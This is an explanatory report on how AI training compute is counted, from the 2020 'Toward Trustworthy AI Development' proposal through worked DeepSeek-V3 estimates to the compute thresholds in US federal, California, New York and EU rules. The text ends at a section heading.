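# High-precision compute measurement in Brundage et al. (2020) and the compute thresholds that followed

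## What the 2020 report proposed, and how training compute is counted

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI systems. A single model is usually described by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations counted toward training it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster of chips. Training DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, took more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

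Developers care about this number because it predicts performance. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, by about 11% for every tenfold increase if the developer uses the compute well. If more compute tends to mean a more capable model, governments can use a compute threshold, an amount above which legal duties begin, as an easy way to pick out the models most worth watching. The United States set one at 10^26 operations in 2023, and the EU set one at 10^25 in its 2024 AI Act.

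Both thresholds depend on being able to count training compute. In April 2020, before either existed, Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors pointed out that there was no agreed way to do this. Their report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, is about "verifiable claims", which are statements by a developer that could turn out to be false and that outsiders can test against evidence. Evidence and argument need only show that such a claim is likely or unlikely; mathematical proof isn't required. AI companies had already published many ethical principles, and the co-authors wanted tools for checking whether the companies' behaviour matched them. The report makes ten recommendations on institutions, software and hardware. The ninth, "high-precision compute measurement", is in section 4.2.

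### The proposal in section 4.2

Brundage and colleagues wrote that without a standard for measuring compute, voluntary reports lose much of their value and claims about resources become harder to check. Cloud companies and university clusters already tracked the use of their machines, and many research papers gave some figure for the compute behind a result. But papers used different counting methods, so readers often had to do extra work before they could compare two of them, and developers who wanted to make a checkable statement had no standard form for it.

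Brundage et al. (2020) named three complications in accounting for the compute used by even a single project. The first is mixed precision, the use of number formats of different lengths within one training run. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes much less circuitry than multiplying two 64-bit numbers, yet each counts as one operation in a simple tally. Projects may also run on mixed hardware, and an hour on one kind of chip does not represent the same amount of compute as an hour on another. Finally, many projects build on a pretrained model, and it is unclear whether the compute used to train that model should count toward the later project's total.

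Brundage et al. foresaw two uses for better compute figures, besides making research results easier to compare. An auditor might notice that a lab has more computing power available than it reportedly used on the audited project, and so discover unreported work. Employees can also better ensure that their organisation behaves responsibly if they know how it divides its computing power, data and staff among different purposes. The auditor, however, needs available and reported computing power in the same unit to compare them. A lab with spare capacity may also be serving customers, running small experiments or leaving chips idle, so the auditor would need an account of everything else the lab did to explain a gap.

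Brundage et al. (2020) recommended that one or more labs "estimate the computing power involved in a single project in great detail" and then "report on the potential for wider adoption of such methods". The estimate was to cover as much of the project's compute as feasible, more precisely than existing reports did. This was a pilot to find out whether standard accounting is possible at all, and they were unsure whether it is. Accounting costs money, nobody had defined what success would look like, and a method might work only for projects with a simple pipeline or produce figures that only experts can read. They therefore did not advocate requiring uniformly comprehensive reporting. They also left open who should see the reports, since companies have commercial secrets and government labs have security concerns; independent auditors might be a way around this. They were optimistic mainly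 because a growing share of computing took place in very large cloud data centres, so a fairly small number of operators could spread a good practice widely.

Researchers were slow to start reporting their compute. According to *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, none of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three big AI conferences in 2021 stated their compute unambiguously. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also found no generally accepted standard for tracking compute. It noted that companies track money under shared accounting rules, and called on standards bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE to start work on an equivalent for compute.

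### The operation count

Standard or no standard, there are two common ways to arrive at a total. The operation count works from the design of the model and needs only its size and the amount of training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments that developers cut text into. Kaplan and colleagues explain the 6. In the forward pass, when a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. It takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, adding 4. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows where the doubling comes from. It lists three matrix multiplications for each linear layer: one going forward,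 one to pass the error signal back through the layer, and one to compute the change in the layer's own weights. The three are the same size, and each takes 2 operations per parameter, for a total of 6.

The formula is an approximation that omits attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the text, because the compute attention needs depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. By Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, attention adds a share of roughly the text length divided by twelve times the model's width. That share was small for the 1,024-token texts they worked with, and it often still is. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an expert study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applied the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% below a detailed calculation.

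A much bigger error can come from counting the wrong parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model: it has 671 billion parameters in all but sends each token through only 37 billion of them, and the rest do no arithmetic for that token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the operation count is

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Anyone who put in all 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too much and well past the EU's threshold.

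In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) later gave a fuller figure of about 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from the shorthand. Over all of pretraining (the long first phase, on general text), that comes to 3.7 × 10^24 operations, 13% more than the shorthand gives.

Attention accounts for nearly all of the difference. They report training speed in two ways, one counting the full table of token-to-token comparisons and the other counting only half of it, since a language model doesn't compare a token with later ones. Dividing each speed by the number of tokens each chip processed per second gives about 280 and 250 billion operations per token, so half the table takes about 30 billion. Subtracting the other half from 250 billion leaves 220 billion, almost exactly the shorthand figure.

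### The hardware count

The hardware count starts from the machines instead:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second that its maker specifies. Utilisation is the share of that peak a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier steps to finish.

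DeepSeek reports that pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) on Nvidia's H800, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers is about 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, the value implied by Zhao and colleagues' utilisation figures. At that speed, the chips could have performed about 9.5 × 10^24 operations. The operation count was 3.3 × 10^24, so utilisation was about 35%.

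DeepSeek-V3's utilisation was about 17% if measured against the chips' 8-bit peak, which is twice the 16-bit peak. The run used the kind of mixed precision that Brundage and colleagues had worried about. DeepSeek ran most of the matrix multiplications in an 8-bit format and kept attention, the output layer and several other parts in 16 or 32 bits, so no single peak speed is right for the whole run. Zhao and colleagues use the 16-bit peak and get 39% or 44%, depending on whether they count half of the attention matrix or all of it. This one training run therefore has at least four defensible utilisation figures, and the highest is about two and a half times the lowest.

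This is no great trouble for DeepSeek, which knows its own model and can begin from the operation count. An outsider who has only the chip-hours is much worse off, and has to guess. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the typical range of utilisation for language models. If the developer has not disclosed the number format, that is a second guess. For DeepSeek-V3's 2.664 million chip-hours, the possible answers look like this:

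| Guess at utilisation | With the 16-bit peak | With the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 3.8 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 5.7 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The highest guess is six times the lowest and exceeds the EU's threshold. The 8-bit column does not contain the right answer, because this run's utilisation against the 8-bit peak was below the usual range. A published utilisation rate helps only if the developer also states which peak it was measured against. Because DeepSeek trained mostly in 8 bits, a reader might apply its 39% utilisation to the 8-bit peak and get 7.4 × 10^24, double the engineers' figure.

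For reasons like these, *Please Report Your Compute* rejects a statement of hardware and training time as a substitute for a FLOP total, and asks developers to give the number format as well. But chip-hours are what outsiders are most likely to get. The operation count requires the model's architecture and dataset size, which developers may regard as trade secrets, whereas a cloud provider could help to confirm roughly how much computing capacity a developer had. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware count to regulators partly for this reason. They find that the two methods give similar results when all the inputs are available, and differ by at most a factor of two when some are guesses. A difference of that size is tolerable in a historical chart of AI progress, but it may determine whether the law applies to a model near a legal threshold.

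### What became of the pilot

In the absence of a standard, the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry association, published counting rules in its 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The rules count all operations equally, whatever the number format, on the grounds that the number of operations mainly drives capability. Developers may either count operations directly or estimate them from hardware use. The Forum considers the operation count more precise. Its hardware count multiplies chip-days by peak speed, with no allowance for utilisation. For DeepSeek-V3 this would overstate the total almost threefold even at the 16-bit peak, which does little harm in a first screening because the error is on the side of caution. Approximations are acceptable if together they change the total by less than 5%. This limit is stricter than it looks, since for DeepSeek-V3 the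 shorthand with the 6 gives a total 11% below the engineers' own figure.

The Forum also excludes two kinds of work from the total. One is recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again for the backward pass, as DeepSeek did to some extent. These extra operations run on the chips but don't make the model more capable, so excluding them seems right if compute is meant to stand in for capability.

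The Forum's other exclusion, of discarded versions and branches of a model, is harder to defend. The Forum excludes them because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. But developers run experiments to learn which data and settings to use in the final run, so what they learn does influence the model. The exclusion may be acceptable for a threshold that sorts models by likely capability. But Brundage and colleagues' auditor wants to know how a lab used its chips, and a total that omits the discarded work could leave out most of that use.

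The best evidence of how much a count of final training runs alone could miss comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit lab. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) studied Ai2's OLMo series, whose largest model has 13 billion parameters. They logged the power draw of one server in each run more than once a second and scaled the result up to all the servers in use. Besides the final training runs, they counted 813 development runs: failed attempts, searches for good settings, and trials of design changes. Development took 680,000 of the 1.65 million chip-hours used in total, and 459 megawatt-hours of electricity. The final runs took 913 megawatt-hours, so development accounted for about a third of the energy used.

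DeepSeek's headline total of 2.788 million chip-hours covers pretraining, an extension to longer texts, and the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total excludes prior research and trial runs. Its cost table also has no line for making DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model from which DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning in the last stage of training. The 2020 report described a similar complication with pretrained models.

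Ai2 has since repeated the exercise on a larger project. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 8.34 million chip-hours for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and found that development took 82.2% of them. They give the development share in the 2025 paper as about 50% of total compute. However, that paper reported development as 50% of final training, or a third of the combined energy, so the share rose more steeply than they describe. It rose mainly because newer models go through more stages after pretraining, each with its own trials. Development made up 68.5% of the chip-hours in pretraining and more than 91% in every stage of post-training.

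This project also used mixed hardware. Ai2 generated artificial training text on a supercomputer with AMD processors, which took another 4.9 million processor-hours. Morrison, Smith and Strubell warn that these hours are not comparable with hours on Nvidia chips and exclude them from the 8.34 million, though one of their summary tables adds the two together, for a total of 13.2 million. The Nvidia hours also differ in how much computation they represent. During reinforcement learning, a late stage in which a model is trained on problems with checkable answers, the chips that update the model were idle about three-quarters of the time while they waited for other chips to generate answers. Because of these differences, no single utilisation rate would convert the hours of such a project into operations.

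Ai2's work is still the closest match to what Brundage and colleagues asked for. Ai2 counted all the work on one project, including what it discarded, and reported on whether other labs could do the same. Morrison, Smith and Strubell conclude that they could, contrary to the common claim that such detail is impractical. But Ai2 was studying environmental impact, so it reported chip-hours, energy, carbon and water, not FLOP. An outsider can convert the final runs because Ai2 publishes model sizes and token counts. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, trained on 5.6 trillion tokens, comes to about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Converting the development runs from hours and energy would again require guessing the utilisation rate, which was probably lower than for the final runs because research work tends to use chips less fully. Ai2 also had an easier task than the companies the thresholds are meant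 for, because its OLMo 2 model is at less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a lab that gives its models away has fewer secrets to protect.

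## The 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110 and the state laws that followed

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article from the Institute for Law & AI, the order introduced the first compute threshold in actual use.

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. The term covers general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons. The companies had to report current and planned training, who held a model's weights (its parameters), how they protected the weights, and how the model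 did in red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

The secretary of commerce was to decide which models and clusters were subject to the order's reporting requirements, and to update that decision regularly. Until the secretary did so, the requirements applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. They also applied to any cluster whose machines sat in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

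A cluster would reach the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second with about 100,000 of the H800 chips DeepSeek used, counted at their 16-bit peak speed, or 50,000 at their 8-bit peak. The order did not specify a number format, so an owner of 70,000 such chips could have argued either that the cluster met the threshold or that it didn't. A cluster exactly at the threshold would take less than twelve days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about a month at 40% utilisation.

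### The proposed reporting rule

The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from companies to find out whether American industry can supply what national defence needs. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting regular (Federal Register, 2024). The bureau argued that military equipment would increasingly depend on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them, how reliable they were and how well companies protected them.

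Under the proposal, a company would email the Bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a large enough training run, or acquiring a large enough cluster, or planned to do so within six months. The Bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Once it had nothing more to report, it would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The Bureau also changed some of the order's technical conditions:

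| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Over 10^26 operations per model | Over 10^26 operations per training run |
| Biological models | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Clusters | 10^20 operations per second, links over 100 Gbit/s, one data centre | Over 10^20 operations per second, links over 300 Gbit/s |

The order specified only "integer or floating-point operations", which suggests that every operation counts the same whatever its number format. The proposed rule added that a multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, counts as two operations. The 6 in the operation count assumes the same convention, and counting a multiply-accumulate as one operation would halve the total. The rule also defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including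 fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). It required cluster owners to ignore sparsity, a chip feature that skips zeros and lets makers advertise a higher peak speed.

The threshold applied to a "training run", but the Bureau did not explain whether a developer should add the operations used in pretraining and later reinforcement learning together. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold only if the two were added. The proposal also did not cover recomputation, or models that start from another company's pretrained model, which was one of the complications in the 2020 report.

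Neither text set up a way to check the count. The Bureau could ask follow-up questions and send back incomplete answers, but the process included no audit. The total number of operations wasn't on the list of topics for the Bureau's questions, although the Bureau was free to add it. A company could therefore have complied by reporting that a run was above 10^26, without revealing by how much. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect a company's records and premises and to take sworn testimony. The Bureau quoted that passage in its proposal but set out no procedure for using these powers to check a compute figure.

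Another part of section 4.2 came closer to an outside check, because it would have provided a source of information besides the developer. It directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used a large cluster to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. But the requirement covered only foreign customers, and the reports had to include little more than the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

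On 26 January 2024 the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, and the proposed rule refers to companies that completed it. The law makes their answers confidential, so the public has learned nothing from the survey about any company's compute. Eight months later, the Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that 10^26 was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use, so the answers were probably more about plans and clusters than about finished models.

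The rule was still only a proposal when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The argument over using compute at all

By then the choice of compute as the trigger had both defenders and critics. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, make a detailed case for it. A developer has to plan the size of a training run, so it can estimate the compute in advance, but it can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Developers have little to gain from evading the threshold, since using less compute generally produces a weaker model. And a cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data.

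Heim and Koessler claim only that compute works as a first filter. They consider it a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the risk it poses. Crossing the threshold should therefore lead to notification and closer testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reaches much the same conclusion.

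Heim and Koessler don't think the lack of a counting standard matters much, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that undercounts by a factor of two delays its own coverage by about six months. Their argument is reasonable for a developer that keeps scaling up, but for one whose models stay near the threshold, the counting rule could determine whether it is covered for years.

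They also recommend counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much and, apart from one small robotics model, took at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. That argument has held up less well, since developers now put their models through more stages after pretraining. It is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's figure that improvements made after pretraining can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute. At the top of that range, a model pretrained with 10^25 operations would perform like one pretrained with 2 × 10^26.

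The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she gives too little attention to what the thresholds are for. A threshold used as a first filter can be wrong about individual models and still be useful, provided that someone looks more closely at the models above it. But this closer look doesn't cover dangerous models below the threshold, and better algorithms will tend to increase their number.

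The speed of that change is the more serious problem. The Institute for Law & AI's article cites research which found that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If so, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold in about two and a half years. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would take 10^25 by the spring of 2026.

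Regulators could lower the threshold over time, but Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are fairly harmless. As chips and algorithms improve, a fixed threshold also covers smaller developers with less money, for whom the duties are a heavier burden. Regulators could combine compute with other tests, such as a model's measured capabilities or its number of users, but that information becomes available later than the compute figure.

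How low the threshold should be surely depends on what companies above it have to do. A threshold that is too low does little harm if they only have to send a notification, but it does more if they have to pay for audits or wait for permission to release a model.

### The same number in state law

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have explicitly treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a new covered model. After the veto Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill meant to put their recommendations into law, and it took effect in 2026.

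SB 53 adopted the federal threshold: a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point. It covers developers once they begin a training run that they intend to take past that threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes two levels of duty. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also summarise their risk assessments and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

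The statute is clearer than the federal proposal about what to count. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The developer in the example above would have to add its 8 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations, and would be covered. A startup that fine-tunes another company's very large model might also have to count the original run, depending on how a court reads the definition. The definition does not address recomputation or abandoned runs.

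SB 53 does not require a developer to disclose a model's total training compute. The transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar facts, but not its compute. Each developer decides whether its model exceeds the threshold. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that wrongly puts its model at 9 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, does not have to publish anything that an outsider could use to check the figure. An employee might report the mistake, but the bill's whistleblower protection is for staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and an engineer who tracks the chips may not qualify.

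The committee's analysis also lists provisions that legislators removed. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030 and let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The law instead requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature. Defenders of compute thresholds rely on the possibility of updating them, which in California now requires a new law.

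*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. This may work for risk assessments, but it can't work the same way for compute, because companies don't have to make a claim about it.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a more complex definition, which required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The bill also covered some much cheaper models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can produce a capable model with little compute, so the clause closed one of the gaps that worry critics of compute thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments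 that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since passed its own law. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), describes all three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### 10^25 or 10^26

By late 2026 both California and Congress were considering stricter rules. Newsom signed a law on certifying independent organisations to review AI models, and the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed that September, leading to a state report in November. According to the governor's office in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. If the baseline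 applied to every developer, it would matter less whether a model had crossed the 10^26 threshold. Independent testers would also be well placed to check a compute total during training, if the state asked them to.

In Congress, the argument is about the compute threshold. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill by the AI developer Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quoted a company spokesperson as saying the draft contained "sensible policies". According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft classifies models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, the same threshold as the EU's and a tenth of California's.

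David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. He later argued, on 30 November, that leading models now take around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

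Sacks is right that a training run of 10^25 operations is within reach of companies much smaller than Anthropic. At the efficiency of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, it would take about 8 million chip-hours, or $16 million at the rental price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. That excludes the cost of research and failed runs, but a well-funded startup could afford it, and the price will probably keep falling. The same calculation for 10^26 operations gives $160 million.

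His figure of 10^27 is a weaker argument for keeping the threshold high. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has stated that most of its 2026 models fall below 10^26, so a threshold at that level would miss them. The estimate of algorithmic progress also supports a lower threshold, because one meant to stay at the same level of capability since 2023 would by now be somewhat below 10^25. Lawmakers could address the cost to small firms separately. Under a revenue test like California's, a small company would avoid the heavier duties however much compute it used.

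## The EU AI Act's 10^25 presumption and its rules for counting

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, uses the lower of those two thresholds and gives it a weaker legal effect. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption, which the model's provider can contest, that the model is among the most capable, whereas California defines any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model. A provider is the company or other body that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The EU's rules for counting compute are also much more detailed.

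### From the threshold to the duties

Article 51 of the Act classifies models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" if they have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act leaves it to the European Commission, the EU's executive, to specify tests for these capabilities. It also presumes that a model has them if the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

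Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate the total compute before pretraining starts, since developers allocate compute before a large training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has to notify the Commission then. If it is below, the provider has to keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life, in case the total reaches the threshold.

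The notification must give the total in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider estimated it. SB 53 and the Commerce Department's proposed rule required less. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and assess and reduce the model's risks for as long as it is in development or use. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their model is a systemic-risk model. All these duties began on 2 August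 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

A provider that disagrees with the classification can send its arguments along with the notification. It has to show that the model is not among the most advanced, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. The European Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model harmless, because it regards safeguards as part of the provider's duties. It does consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a better chance of succeeding with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 than with one at 10^26. The duties apply while the Commission is deciding and end only if it accepts the arguments.

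The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page, include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the dataset as well as compute. This power lets the EU deal with the efficient but dangerous models that worry critics of compute thresholds, if someone notices them. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

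### What counts toward the total

Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, says that the total covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". It names pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission considers a complete list impossible because methods change so quickly. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It gives these examples:

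| Activity | Must the provider count it? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |
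| Exploratory research and failed data experiments that only teach the developers something | No |
| Training a "parent" model for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Recomputation to save memory | No |

The exclusion of exploratory research probably removes the most compute. Development work made up most of Ai2's chip-hours for Olmo 3, and an EU total would presumably omit much of it. Like the Frontier Model Forum's total, it would therefore be of little use to an auditor.

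The exclusion of a parent model's training compute in distillation is harder to reconcile with the general rule, since that training clearly contributes to what the smaller model can do. One practical reason for the exclusion is that even a tiny model distilled from a very large one would otherwise exceed 10^25. But it leaves a gap that the distillation clause in New York's 2025 bill would have closed. If the parent generates private training text for the smaller model, the compute used to generate that text still counts. For DeepSeek-V3, that would mean adding the compute DeepSeek-R1 used to produce training examples, but not the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

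Providers may use the operation count, the hardware count or any other method that is accurate enough. All operations count equally, whatever the number format. If a provider uses several kinds of chip, it can average their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each. The total includes the compute used to produce any pretrained weights. Five years after the 2020 report, the Commission had a rough answer to each of the three complications the report named. The averaging, for example, is exact only if every kind of chip achieves the same utilisation.

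The guidelines give the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens only for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3, the provider has to work out the number of operations per pass.

### A borderline case

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider should also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. This margin is much looser than the Frontier Model Forum's 5%, but a careless hardware count could still fall outside it. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples. Applying that assumption to DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours at the 16-bit peak gives 4.7 × 10^24. The engineers' own figure of 3.7 × 10^24 is 22% lower, which is within the margin. At the 8-bit peak, the same assumption gives 9.5 × 10^24,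 which is far outside the margin and almost at the 10^25 threshold.

Suppose a developer estimates its total at 8.5 × 10^24. If the estimate meets the 30% standard, the true value lies between about 6.0 × 10^24 and 11.1 × 10^24. Because the estimate is below 10^25, the developer does not have to notify the Commission yet, but it must keep monitoring. The Act itself contains no margin of error, so a model that actually took 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold even if the estimate was below it.

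By the same arithmetic, the 30% margin affects a model's legal status only if the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP, so 30% is precise enough for most models. DeepSeek-V3 is at less than half of the lower figure, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is at seven times the upper one.

The inclusion rules can matter just as much as precision. Say the developer's 8.5 × 10^24 covers pretraining and fine-tuning. It also used another model, with 200 billion active parameters, to write 5 trillion tokens of practice text, and kept the best tenth for training. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter, so the text took

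2 × (200 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the text is private, all of this compute counts, including the compute used to generate the nine-tenths that the developer discarded. The total is then 1.05 × 10^25, and the developer has to notify the Commission. Counting only the text it kept would have given 8.7 × 10^24. If the text is publicly accessible, the developer need not count any of this compute, and the total stays at 8.5 × 10^24, even though the finished model is the same.

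The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. That makes sense for text collected from the web, but not for text that the developer generated and then published, and the guidelines make no exception for this case. A developer just above the threshold could therefore try to get below it by publishing a synthetic dataset. The Commission might object that the compute still counts under the general rule because it contributed to the model's capabilities.

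### Models built on other models

If the original provider trains its model further, the added compute counts toward that model's total. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. In 2025 it acknowledged that few modifications passed this threshold. If the original is a systemic-risk model, a company that passes the threshold takes on the systemic-risk duties for the new version.

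Under this rule, two modified models with the same total compute can be treated differently if the original models were just below the threshold. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it with another 3 × 10^24. The addition is more than a third of the original model's compute, so the company becomes a provider. It must also count the original model's compute, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so it has to notify the Commission. If the original took 9 × 10^24 and the company adds 2 × 10^24, the total is the same but the addition is less than a third. The company would not normally be a provider, and the original developer's own total is still 9 × 10^24, so neither would have to notify the Commission, although the finished model took more than 10^25. The one-third mark is only indicative, however, and the Commission could decide such a case differently.

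If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the company has to use a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as its threshold. If the original took 5 × 10^25, a third of the actual figure would have been about 1.7 × 10^25, five times as much. The rule is therefore stricter for companies that build on a model whose developer keeps its compute secret.

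### What the AI Office can check

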